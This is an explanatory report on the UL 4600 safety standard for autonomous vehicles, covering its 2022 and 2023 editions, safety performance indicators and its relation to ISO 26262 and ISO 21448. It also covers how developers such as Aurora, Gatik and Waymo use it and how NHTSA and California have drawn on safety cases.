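# UL 4600 after publication: later editions, use by developers and regulators, and the case for and against it

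## What UL 4600 requires, and what the 2022 and 2023 editions changed

UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is a voluntary American safety standard for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories (2020), the non-profit behind the UL standards for household electrical goods, published the first edition on 1 April 2020. Its standards arm is now called UL Standards & Engagement, and a separate company, UL Solutions, sells testing and assessment. The document is almost 300 pages long and contains no driving test. To conform, a developer must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

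UL 4600 grew out of a talk in April 2018, a month after an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Mike Wagner, chief executive of the autonomy-safety company Edge Case Research, spoke about self-driving development at an Underwriters Laboratories event. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Deborah Prince, who managed standards at Underwriters Laboratories, then began talking with him about writing a standard. Philip Koopman, Edge Case Research's chief technology officer and an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the original proposal and was the lead technical contributor.

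Prince explained her choice of a safety case in a Center for Auto Safety podcast interview, *UL 4600*. Developers were using different technologies in different places, and she doubted that a committee drafting fixed requirements would have had a standard even after five years. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that "We're standardizing the safety case," not the product.

### Claim, argument and evidence

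A safety case is made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in slides for Edge Case Research, matched the claims to the question "What does safe mean?", the arguments to "Why do we think it's safe?" and the evidence to "Where's the data?"

Koopman (2021) gives the example of a claim that the system avoids pedestrians, supported by the argument that it detects them and steers around them. This divides into smaller claims: the vehicle detects pedestrians, it manoeuvres around those it has detected, and it stops if it can't. Each needs its own tests, simulations or analysis. If the detection tests all took place in daylight, the claim about detection holds only for daylight, and the developer must either test at night or keep the vehicle off the road after dark.

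The second option is to narrow the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. The developer still has to address the conditions it excludes. The scope text of the current edition gives the example of a developer who excludes snow (UL, 2023). Unforecast snow may still fall during a trip, so the developer has to argue that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane, and show with evidence that snow is rare enough in that place for the occasional stop to be an acceptable risk.

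In UL 4600, the "item" is everything the safety case covers, meaning the vehicle and any infrastructure, services and support that its safety depends on, such as route planning on a remote server. Risk applies to the item as a whole. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the standard counts damage to property and the environment as losses, as well as injury and death. They also note a peculiarity in its definition of "safe": an item is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. The developer therefore decides what "safe" will mean and then has to show that the item meets it.

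### Prompt elements

This freedom is limited mainly by a very long list of topics, called prompt elements, that the developer has to consider in the safety case. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), the prompt elements are listed under numbered clauses in chapters 5 to 17, which form the core of the standard. Each prompt is either mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, in descending order of obligation, or labelled a "pitfall", a warning about a known way to go wrong. For instance, measuring the developer's own safety culture is highly recommended.

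Some prompts cover quite unusual situations. Mobility Engineering cited lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Others came from experience. Prince told the Center for Auto Safety about a system whose overall score of above 90 per cent on test data hid its failure to detect anything yellow, the colour that road workers in Pennsylvania wear.

A developer must consider the prompts but need not build a vehicle that copes with all of them. The developer may show that a topic does not apply, or exclude a situation, such as driving in snow, and defend the exclusion. UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for a good safety case, and expects design teams to identify additional hazards.

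### Safety performance indicators

A safety case rests on assumptions that may turn out false on the road, so Chapter 16 requires the developer to include safety performance indicators (SPIs). The first edition defined these loosely, as performance metrics related to safety, and people began to use the name for metrics that had little to do with safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) proposed a stricter definition, in which an SPI must have a measured value, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that fails if the value crosses the threshold. The third edition added a more precise definition for what it calls one preferred form of SPI, and the wording that Ratiu and colleagues quote from the standard is Koopman and Kane's.

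The share of objects a camera misses becomes an SPI once the developer has worked out a tolerable rate and tied it to the claim that the vehicle detects pedestrians. Whether a rate of 1 per cent is tolerable depends on what the other sensors catch. If the rate rises above the limit, the claim is false and the developer has to repair the safety case. Often only data from the whole fleet can show whether the rate is over the limit. If the limit is one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one the developer allowed for, or the start of a trend.

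Under UL 4600, lagging indicators such as collisions, which record harm already done, are not enough without leading indicators such as missed detections. Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen group companies, still see limits to the method, because a claim can be false while its SPI looks fine and a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by looking for crashes that no lower-level SPI gave warning of.

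### Assessment, and what the standard leaves out

To establish conformance, the development team assesses its own safety case, and then someone independent of the team assesses it. The independent assessor may work for the same company, although Koopman told Mobility Engineering that he encourages developers to use an outside firm. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) says that the assessment report states how far the developer has met the requirements but does not disclose the safety case, and that the developer need not show the technical content to the public or any third party. Conformance also brings no certificate or label, so a company can conform without anyone outside knowing.

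The standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, which is a standing objection to using safety cases in regulation. It also doesn't cover the ethics of releasing a product or rules for road-testing prototypes under a human safety driver, and it doesn't require a set number of test miles. UL (2023) explained when introducing the third edition that the developer must instead argue that its mix of analysis, simulation, closed-course driving and public-road testing is adequate, both for the first release and for each software update.

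Another limit on UL 4600's scope concerns human takeover. UL gives the example of a vehicle that should never hand control to a passenger but does so anyway, with three seconds' warning. The safety case covers the unwanted handover, but not whether three seconds is long enough for a person to take over.

### The second edition, March 2022

The second edition came out on 15 March 2022. Seven task groups had drafted the proposals, and most of the changes were clarifications. The official list of changes, in Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), is terse, and readers must infer what problem some of the changes were meant to fix.

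The most substantial change was to assessment. Under the first edition, the independent assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable, and left the technical judgement to experts inside the development team. Koopman, author of *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022), wrote on the day the new edition was published that the independent assessor would now examine the technical substance as well as the form. The new edition also renamed the team's own review from "self-audit" to "self-assessment", which is more accurate because the team creates and vets its safety case as well as checking paperwork.

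The committee tidied up the terminology and structure of the safety case requirements in section 5. This matters because an assessor must now judge an argument on its merits, and so needs to know what counts as a claim and what supports it. The committee also brought the standard's vocabulary closer to that of other safety standards, such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

Section 6 (faults, hazards and risks) also changed, including its treatment of the hazard log, the developer's running record of known hazards. If a hazard isn't in the log, the safety case is unlikely to address it.

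Two revisions concern perception, which section 8 covers. Because UL 4600 prescribes no particular sensor, the developer has to show that its chosen sensors will find the relevant objects, even though sensors return incomplete and misleading data. After detecting an object, the system has to track it from one moment to the next. Koopman and Widen describe a crash in which detection worked but tracking failed. A robotaxi following a bus with a pivot in the middle detected both halves, but it tracked the front half, ignored the back half, and drove into the back half.

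The committee also added a requirement, in 7.3.1.2, for safe exit on demand. A taxi passenger can tell the driver to pull over, but a vehicle with no driver has to let people out on its own. The listing calls for exit that is "unconditional" as well as safe. These two requirements conflict on a motorway, so the developer has to explain how the vehicle gets to a place where stepping out is acceptably safe.

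### The third edition, March 2023

The first edition used light road vehicles, for passengers or cargo, as its worked example. Underwriters Laboratories at first planned a separate document for heavy trucks, UL 4600-2, with work due to start in autumn 2020. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* reports that the committee members concluded trucks did not differ enough from cars to justify a separate document, and the two panels merged. The third edition, dated 17 March 2023, added trucks to the main standard, largely through trucking-specific examples, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

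In one of those examples, from the scope text, a truck drives over a paved median to get around a blocked road. It may end up in a lane of oncoming traffic, or off the road altogether, before it can return to its own lane. For a car doing the same, the developer would argue that it detects the oncoming traffic and waits for a gap. But trucks have a larger turning radius, a longer stopping distance and a trailer, which the software vendor Perforce (2025) cites in explaining why developers cannot easily reuse software written for cars. The truck developer would therefore also have to claim, and support with evidence, that the trailer clears the obstacle when the cab does, that the gap in traffic is long enough for the whole combination, and that the truck can still stop if the gap closes. Without that evidence, the developer can rule out the manoeuvre, but then has to argue that a truck stopped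 in front of the blockage is an acceptable risk.

The scope now also covers vehicles that travel as a team, such as a platoon, a line of trucks driving close together at matched speed. The developer may define the item as one truck in a platoon or as the whole platoon. If the item is the whole platoon, the safety case can treat the spacing and coordination between trucks as parts of one system. In that case, the team must function "without reducing the safety of any one vehicle". This appears to stop a developer from accepting more danger for the last truck to improve average safety across the platoon.

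New requirements in 10.6.6 and 10.6.7 cover behaviour after an incident. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) lists some of the additions, including examples of crashed vehicles left in unsafe positions, hazards from parts of the vehicle switching on, and instructions for handling an incident safely. The need for such requirements became clear later that year, when a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Koopman and Widen recount that after stopping, the robotaxi lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath.

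### How revisions pass, and which edition is current

Anyone may propose a change at any time if they supply the wording and a reason. The current rules, UL Standards & Engagement's *ULSE Inc. ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025), require a public review and a vote by the technical committee. Voting stays open for at least 14 days unless all ballots come in sooner. A change passes if more than half the committee returns a ballot and at least two thirds of those voting approve, not counting abstentions and irrelevant objections. In a committee of 40, 21 ballots and 14 approvals could be enough. A member who votes no must give technical reasons. The other members see the objection and the attempt to resolve it, and have at least two weeks to change their votes, or four if the text has changed in substance.

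No single interest, such as producers or regulators, may hold more than half the seats, and the target is a third. An organisation normally has one vote. The panel that approved the first edition had 31 members, from companies including Aurora, Intel, Nissan and Uber as well as the US Department of Transportation, an insurer and the Center for Auto Safety. In 2026 UL Standards & Engagement put the membership at nearly 40. Stakeholders without a vote may comment and make proposals, and Prince counted more than 200 shortly before the third edition appeared. She also said Waymo, the robotaxi operator, was not on the committee.

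Because the standard is revised often, developers may have to rework a safety case that runs to thousands of questions. The standard therefore lets them keep to an older edition for a "reasonable" transition period and still claim conformance, according to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

That provision has had little use lately. In 2020 Underwriters Laboratories expected to update the standard about once a year. The second edition took almost two years and the third followed twelve months later, but nothing has replaced it since. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits the process, still listed UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent edition in June 2026, and in late November UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles* page did not mention a fourth. Under the 2025 procedures, the publisher should try to revise or reaffirm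 a standard within five years, or by March 2028 for the third edition. ANSI withdraws its approval after ten years without either.

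## How developers use UL 4600 alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

UL 4600 supplements the safety standards that vehicle engineers already use. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes it as an umbrella that other standards fit under. Developers can conform to UL 4600 without using any particular one of them, although Koopman expected most teams to use ISO 26262 or MIL-STD-882, a US military standard for system safety. Companies that build driverless road vehicles usually name ISO 26262, on functional safety, and ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The US federal regulator of vehicle safety, NHTSA (2020), listed functional safety and SOTIF alongside UL 4600 when it asked for comments on a safety framework for automated driving.

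### What each standard covers

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. Engineers rate each hazardous event's severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability (how easily the driver or other people involved could avoid the harm). Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. For software, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that developers must write safety requirements, verify each unit and test the units together.

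ISO 26262 gives the levels in a table, but adding up the ratings produces the same result. Severity runs from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means hard to control. A total of ten gives level D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. For example, a fault that weakens the brakes might have severity 3 and exposure 4. If almost any driver could cope by pressing the pedal harder, controllability is 1, and the total of eight gives level B. In a vehicle with no driver to press the pedal, controllability becomes 3 and the same fault goes to level D.

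A developer could treat every hazard in a driverless vehicle as uncontrollable. This is cautious, but controllability then no longer distinguishes between hazards, and many more parts end up at the highest level. Alternatively, the developer could give the automated driving system credit for responding to hazards as a driver would. That is reasonable when the fault is in the brakes and the computer is working, but circular when the fault is in the computer. People outside the vehicle can still react, and a pedestrian who can tell what the vehicle is about to do is more likely to get out of the way. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes measuring this as "predictability", along with "transferability", which concerns how robust the system is in scenarios already known to be unsafe. These are research proposals, and ISO 26262 still uses controllability.

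ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though the hardware works and the software runs as written. For example, a low sun may dazzle a camera, or a neural network may miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such shortfalls, then change the design or restrict where the vehicle drives. These hazards are a large part of the safety problem for driverless vehicles, which rely heavily on sensors and on software trained on examples.

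In *Setting a New Standard for Safe, Scalable Driverless Operations* (2024), the trucking company Gatik explains that it wants more than ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 because both were written for vehicles with a human driver on board. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, also judge the two standards insufficient for automated driving. Besides steering and braking, a human driver does things like notice a burning smell, wipe a dirty headlamp or tell a child to sit down. A developer who removes the driver has to give each of these jobs to a machine or another person, or argue that nobody needs to do it.

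UL 4600 requires one argument for the whole item. The developer can use work done for ISO 26262 as evidence for claims about faults, and work done for ISO 21448 as evidence for claims about how the item performs when nothing has failed. The developer then adds claims about other topics, such as maintenance, remote support and safety culture. UL also counts ISO 21434, the cybersecurity standard, among the foundations of a complete safety case.

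Two newer ISO documents overlap with these standards. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for components that use artificial intelligence, and gives guidance on arguing that such components are safe. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of a complete automated driving system. It is closer to UL 4600 because it has its own definition of a safety case. Mudunuri and colleagues recommend using it with UL 4600, with UL 4600 providing the structure of the argument and ISO/TS 5083 providing risk criteria and validation metrics. The risk criteria are useful because UL 4600 lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable.

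### An invented example: mud on a truck's lidar

According to UL Standards & Engagement, the questions a trucking company should be able to answer include one about a sensor covered in mud. In an invented example, a driverless truck has a forward-facing lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Software checks whether mud is blocking the lidar, and depot staff inspect and wipe it before every trip. One wet morning, the lidar fails to detect a stopped car. Any of three problems could have caused this.

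ISO 26262 covers the first possibility, that a circuit inside the lidar has failed and the sensor has stopped sending data. The engineers should have rated the hazard, set an integrity level and designed a response, such as slowing down and stopping with the help of the other sensors. Their evidence might include tests in which they deliberately broke the circuit.

The circuit may instead be fine, but a thin film of mud is absorbing most of the laser light. Few pulses come back, so the data look much like those from an empty road. The blockage-detection software misses the film because its engineers tested it on thick mud. ISO 21448 covers this case because every part is working as designed, but the design isn't good enough. If the software is a trained network, ISO/PAS 8800 is relevant too, and the engineers would have to check whether the training data contained enough examples of thin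 mud.

The last possibility is that a technician in a hurry skipped the inspection. Both ISO standards address what happens after the sale. ISO 26262 covers service instructions, and ISO 21448 calls for safety activities during operation. But even if the developer writes good instructions, the depot's staff may not follow them. The UL 4600 item includes support processes, and the scope text published by ANSI lists maintenance as one of the human contributions to safety. The developer therefore has to claim that the inspections take place and support that claim with evidence, such as spot checks or a dispatch system that won't release a truck without a completed inspection record.

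The main benefit of a single safety case is that it brings together assumptions that different people have made separately. The engineers who studied blockages may have assumed that every truck leaves the depot with a clean lidar, while the depot manager may have let inspections slip because the truck can detect mud by itself. Each assumption looks reasonable in its own file, but together they leave nobody responsible for keeping the lidar clean. An assessor who reads both in one argument has a chance to notice that each relies on the other. The same problem can arise with bought-in parts. For example, a lidar maker may have assumed that its product would be fitted to a car that goes through a car wash every week. UL advises companies that assemble a vehicle to confirm their suppliers' safety arguments.

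Suppose the safety case includes a claim that a blockage goes undetected no more than once per 100,000 miles. The rate of undetected blockages is then an SPI, with that limit as its threshold. Four blockages go undetected in the fleet's first 100,000 miles.

The four events could be bad luck, but that is unlikely. If the true rate were exactly one per 100,000 miles and the events were independent, their number would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. The chance of exactly k events would then be 1/(e × k!), which is 36.8% for none, 36.8% for one, 18.4% for two and 6.1% for three. These add up to 98.1%, so the chance of four or more is about 1.9%. That chance would be even lower if the true rate were below the limit, so the developer has to reopen the claim.

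The 1.9% is the chance of seeing four or more blockages if the true rate is exactly at the limit, not the probability that the claim is true. If the true rate were four per 100,000 miles, that chance would be about 57%. Repeating the check makes a false alarm more likely. A fleet operating exactly at the limit would have about a 32% chance of at least one result this bad over 20 successive stretches of 100,000 miles. So the developer must investigate, but needn't conclude from the count alone that the whole fleet is unsafe.

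The events are also unlikely to be independent, because wet weather causes the mud. If the four trucks left the same depot on the same wet morning, their events are closer to one independent event than to four. The claim would still fail, because it made no exception for wet mornings, but the developer would know to investigate those conditions.

The count can also be too low, because a truck cannot report a blockage that it failed to detect. Someone has to discover it afterwards, perhaps at the next inspection or from recordings in which the camera detected objects that the lidar missed. If the depot skips inspections, the count may fall while the trucks become more dangerous. Ratiu and colleagues identified this weakness, that an indicator can look healthy when the claim behind it is false. A second SPI, for the share of inspections that staff complete, would help.

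### How far developers have taken it up

A company can use UL 4600 by citing it, borrowing its structure for a safety case, claiming conformance, or having an independent assessor confirm that claim. Companies do not have to announce conformance, so a company may have done more than its public documents show.

Waymo's *Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls UL 4600 a "suggested standard" and describes its approach neutrally, while crediting ISO 26262 with significant insights for the company's hazard analysis. Waymo's later safety case paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, also refers to UL 4600, according to UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE). ULSE mentions that paper and Aurora's *Safety Case 101* to illustrate that companies may treat UL 4600 as guidance rather than as a certification programme. A reference in a paper is fairly weak evidence of use,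 and ULSE, as the standard's publisher, would presumably prefer to name a company that conforms if one had agreed to be named.

Uber ATG, Uber's self-driving division, released a safety case framework for anyone to reuse in July 2019, nine months before the first edition of UL 4600. Nat Beuse, then at Uber, told Mobility Engineering that the company had felt it had a lot to contribute when UL began work on the standard. Some of the resemblance between the two documents may therefore come from Uber's influence on UL 4600 rather than from Uber adopting it. Beuse did not think Uber had finished the job, and said that "Anybody who picks up UL 4600 has work to do."

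In 2021, after Aurora had taken over Uber ATG, two researchers tried to measure how far Uber ATG's framework conformed to UL 4600, although the company had never claimed that it did. They calculated conformance ratios and analysed the structure of the argument. This kind of comparison can show which topics a developer has planned to address, but it can't establish that a vehicle is safe, because a published framework sets out claims without the company's internal evidence.

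**Aurora**, which develops driverless trucks, has borrowed from UL 4600 and adapted it. Beuse moved to Aurora, and *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) gives the fullest account of how a developer fits standards into a safety case. Aurora keeps one large framework of every claim it might need and selects from it to make a safety case for each use. When a human operator supervises the truck, the safety case includes claims about how Aurora hires and trains operators. For driverless trucks, Aurora removes those claims and adds others, such as that the truck can bring itself to a safe state after a fault. Aurora pledged in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* not to launch its driverless trucking product until the safety case for its first driverless operations was complete.

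Aurora's framework brings in standards through claim G5.1.1.1.3, which says that the company continually reviews prevailing standards and best practices and documents its adherence. This falls under the broader claim that Aurora is trustworthy. The evidence might be a procedure for finding new standards and a library of existing ones, with notes on how Aurora conforms to each. Elsewhere in the framework, Beuse and Lieu would expect records that trace each standard to particular engineering requirements. Without that link, a standard could be in the library and have no effect on the truck.

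The claim deliberately names no standard, so Aurora can drop an outdated one without rewriting the argument. This suits the company, which doubted in *Out on the road* (2021) that any single standard would cover all aspects of self-driving safety. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot tell from the claim which standards or editions Aurora follows.

UL 4600 does not cover the road testing of prototypes under human supervision, which Aurora was doing, so the company had to write those claims itself. Beuse and Lieu recommend one owner for each claim, but found this hard to arrange when the evidence comes from several departments. For the muddy lidar, for example, hardware engineers, software engineers and depot staff would each hold part of the evidence. Beuse and Lieu also concluded that outsiders need a summary report, because few people will read through hundreds or thousands of pieces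 of evidence.

A smaller company can start from a template, such as the one Wagner and Carlan (2024) present in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*. It comes from Edge Case Research, the company behind the original UL 4600 proposal. Wagner and Carlan argue that developers need such help even with UL 4600's guidance, because the vehicles are complicated and many regulations and standards apply.

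**Gatik**, which runs short-haul delivery trucks, comes closest to claiming conformance with UL 4600. It hired Edge Case Research to help build its safety case. In 2024, Gatik called UL 4600 the "ideal foundation" for its framework, which it built around meeting the standard's requirements. With Gatik's own additions, the framework has more than 700 "safety portfolios". Gatik also hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to independently assess six areas, including compliance with UL 4600.

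Gatik's *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025) announced a "flawless progress report", but TÜV SÜD had carried out only a preliminary review of Gatik's approach to the safety case and functional safety, using its own Autonomous Vehicle Conformity Framework. Gatik described compliance with the relevant standards as a future step. In 2024 it had promised not to run trucks without a human on board until independent parties had validated the whole framework. Gatik's (2026) account of the mid-2025 launch cited a successful independent review of "critical components" of the framework and did not mention UL 4600. The full assessment may have gone ahead without an announcement, but the public evidence shows only that Gatik borrowed the standard's structure and planned a conformance assessment.

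The distance driven so far is also too short to show whether the claim is true. Gatik reported more than 10,000 driverless miles without an incident, but a fleet at the limit in the lidar example would average only 0.1 undetected blockages over 10,000 miles. At this stage, any judgment of safety has to rest mostly on the safety case.

Motional, a robotaxi developer backed by Hyundai, reports a "tailored application" of ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). Its safety case has three parts that follow the division of labour between the standards fairly closely. One covers faults, redundancy, cybersecurity and misuse, another covers driving competence and SOTIF, and the last covers the organisation and its operations. Motional seems to have borrowed this structure from the standards, but "tailored" leaves open how much of UL 4600 it applies.

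Motional's definition of a safety case is also worded much like UL 4600's, but this is weak evidence that Motional drew on UL 4600, because it could have taken the wording from an older source. Koopman and Widen trace UL 4600's definition to Defence Standard 00-56, a British military standard, and Beuse and Lieu cite the same standard for Aurora's definition.

**Einride**, a Swedish freight company whose autonomous trucks have no cab, says it developed its safety case "in alignment with" standards including UL 4600, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (Einride, 2026). This goes further than just citing the standards, but it isn't a claim to meet every mandatory requirement.

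Einride has, however, had its safety case independently audited. Einride's *Independently assessing the Safety Case for our Autonomous Trucks* reports that Research Institutes of Sweden, a state-owned research organisation, found safety satisfactory for the intended design and operating conditions. The auditors set the scope to match the Swedish transport regulator's trial rules, so the result does not show whether the safety case conforms to UL 4600.

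Other companies have commissioned independent reviews against different criteria. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes against industry best practices and standards. FreightWaves reported that TÜV SÜD also inspected Aurora's safety management, using guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Torc, a trucking developer owned by Daimler Truck, engages a third party to check that its driverless safety case is complete and rigorous. These reviews probably overlap in part with a UL 4600 assessment, but none of these companies appears to have published an independent finding that its safety case conforms to the standard.

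Companies do advertise certificates for the neighbouring standards. UL Solutions (2022) gave the Chinese carmaker Great Wall Motor its first process certificate for ISO 21448, and Awan (2025) reported that Geely, another Chinese carmaker, had received the first AI safety certificate under ISO/PAS 8800:2024. Part of the difference is that UL 4600 conformance comes with no certificate. Conformance may also be harder to achieve. Great Wall Motor's auditors examined a development process, which a company can reuse for many models. A UL 4600 assessor must judge the safety argument for a particular vehicle in a particular environment, including the depot, and the developer must keep that argument valid through every software update.

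## What regulators and legislators took from UL 4600

Regulators and legislators have mostly taken the idea of a safety case from UL 4600 and written their own definition and list of contents for it. Neither the federal government nor California requires developers to conform to the standard. NHTSA cited it in a 2020 request for comments and in a 2025 proposal, but neither led to a binding rule that uses it. In 2026, California made a safety case a condition of a permit, and a bill in Congress would require a safety case nationwide.

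In the United States, a company can put a driverless vehicle on the road without NHTSA's approval if the vehicle meets state law and the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). The FMVSS are binding rules on things like brakes and mirrors, and none of them sets a standard for how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives.

### NHTSA's request for comments, December 2020

When NHTSA asked for ideas on a safety framework in 2020, it distinguished engineering measures, such as metrics and test procedures, from process measures, which concern how a developer finds and reduces risks. It counted UL 4600 and the ISO standards for functional safety and SOTIF as process measures. NHTSA noted that UL 4600, unlike the ISO standards, was written primarily for automated driving. It also called UL 4600 a "draft", although the standard had been published eight months earlier. The agency asked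 how any of the three could be adopted, "either modified or as-is", to help it judge whether an automated driving system met a minimum level of performance or risk.

The law makes this difficult. An FMVSS must be practicable and objective, and a federal appeals court has held that "objective" means that compliance can be measured repeatably. For example, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a parking brake must hold the vehicle still for five minutes on a 20 per cent slope, facing either way. Anyone with the vehicle and such a slope can repeat the test and see whether the vehicle passes. A safety case can't be tested this way, because two competent assessors can disagree about the same argument and UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk that would settle the matter.

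NHTSA did not think a driving test would be enough either, because no obstacle course could come close to reproducing everything an ADS might meet on the road. It was wary of regulating too early. It had once required heavy trucks with air brakes to stop in much shorter distances without locking their wheels, which in effect forced manufacturers to fit antilock devices that proved unreliable. Some trucks lost their brakes entirely, and a court struck down the requirements.

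NHTSA raised the option of encouraging safety cases through guidance, which is not binding but is quicker to issue and revise than a rule. A more extensive version would have developers disclose some or all of the safety case to the agency or the public. Commenters including the Center for Auto Safety, Waymo and the City of New York urged NHTSA to collect and review safety cases. NHTSA used these comments in its next proposal but did not adopt UL 4600 as a rule.

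### AV STEP, January 2025 to June 2026

That proposal, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, came out on 15 January 2025. It described a voluntary programme for manufacturers, developers, fleet operators and companies that fit the systems into vehicles. Participants would have applied with an independent assessment, then reported regularly to NHTSA. In return, they could have shown the public that they accepted federal oversight, and those whose vehicles did not comply with an FMVSS could have sought an exemption through the programme. NHTSA stressed that admission would not be an assurance of safety.

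The proposal's definition of a safety case is close to UL 4600's. The definition NHTSA used in 2020 required the argument to show that a system is "safe". The 2025 version changed this to "acceptably safe", which fits UL 4600's test of acceptable risk, and added that the argument consists of claims.

The assessor would have had to analyse nine aspects of the safety case:

- how it identifies and assesses risks
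- how it manages those risks
- how the developer will maintain or improve safety over time
- whether the safety performance indicators and their thresholds are appropriate
- how the developer will identify traffic laws and make sure the vehicle follows them
- what happens when the system needs a fallback or outside assistance
- human factors, including the behaviour of passengers and other road users
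- the range of situations in which a crash could be imminent
- whether the software tools used to evaluate the system are representative and accurate

Safety performance indicators are the most recognisable overlap with UL 4600. The assessor would also have reviewed the organisation, including whether its leaders discourage staff from reporting problems and whether remote staff work shifts long enough to tire them.

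NHTSA cited UL 4600 only as an example of a standardised safety case framework, and it cited the March 2022 edition, which the third edition had replaced almost two years earlier. The agency did not prescribe a format because developers were using several approaches and it wanted those approaches to evolve.

UL 4600 could still have mattered in practice, because a separate part of the assessment covered industry standards. The assessor would have decided which standards were relevant, reported full, partial or no conformance to each, and examined the developer's reasons for any gap. A developer that had already paid for a UL 4600 assessment could have offered it as evidence, if the new assessor checked that it was sound and still applied. A developer with its own framework would probably have had to explain more, but could still have been admitted.

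UL 4600 fit AV STEP less well for prototypes. AV STEP had one level for vehicles supervised by trained staff and another for vehicles without them. At the supervised level, a claim could rest on the human's ability to step in, even if the evidence about the ADS alone was inadequate. UL 4600 doesn't cover supervised road testing, so it would have been most useful for the driverless level.

AV STEP would have been stricter than UL 4600 about who could assess a safety case. NHTSA would have excluded a company's internal auditors, whom UL 4600 allows, along with any assessor whose fee depended on the result. Applicants would also have had to disclose other assessments they had started on the same subjects, so that they could not quietly abandon an unfavourable review and hire someone else. A UL 4600 assessment can stay private, but NHTSA planned to publish much of the information it received.

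NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. In its official summary, the agency cited its reevaluation of the proposal, the comments and its progress on other ADS initiatives. The law firm Crowell & Moring quoted more specific reasons from the notice. NHTSA had wanted to oversee a substantial volume of driverless operations, but the industry's response suggested that participation would be "minimal". Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessor, which NHTSA considered essential to the programme, and about how federal oversight should relate to state rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents carmakers, had suggested that the programme override state and local frameworks for participants, to encourage companies to join.

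These reasons have more to do with the reporting burden, the assessor and the voluntary design than with the safety case. A company that could already operate without NHTSA's approval had little to gain from volunteering for scrutiny.

### Federal work since the withdrawal

NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) does not mention UL 4600. It mentions safety cases only as a topic at a November 2025 workshop and in a description of the new United Nations rules. The notice, published on 31 July, invited comments for 30 days on guidance for companies that want an exemption to deploy vehicles commercially. Exemptions are now NHTSA's main route for vehicles that don't comply with a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. Under the new process, NHTSA can start with narrow operating conditions and widen them as the system improves, without fixing terms for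 the vehicle's whole life.

NHTSA also announced on 10 March 2026 that it was starting a rulemaking on performance requirements for automated driving, which it expects to produce one or more FMVSS. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the requirements would govern how the vehicles behave on the road. After the withdrawal of AV STEP, the law firm Sidley reported that NHTSA's work on behavioural competencies and how to measure them was still at the pre-rule stage, with no proposal imminent.

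An FMVSS of this kind would be quite different from UL 4600, because NHTSA would have to choose the behaviour, the test and the passing score, which the developer chooses in a UL 4600 safety case. Federal tests could cover common situations and a safety case could cover the rest, but NHTSA has not proposed this combination.

Most of the federal rules proposed so far in 2026 adapt old requirements to vehicles without manual controls. For example, NHTSA has proposed exempting such vehicles from the standards for windscreen wipers and defrosters, since nobody inside needs to see the road to drive.

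### California's permit rules

On 28 April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that require companies to submit what it calls a comprehensive description of a safety case to get a permit for driverless testing or deployment. Companies already needed a permit to test or deploy an autonomous vehicle in the state. The rules also allow driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which California had excluded.

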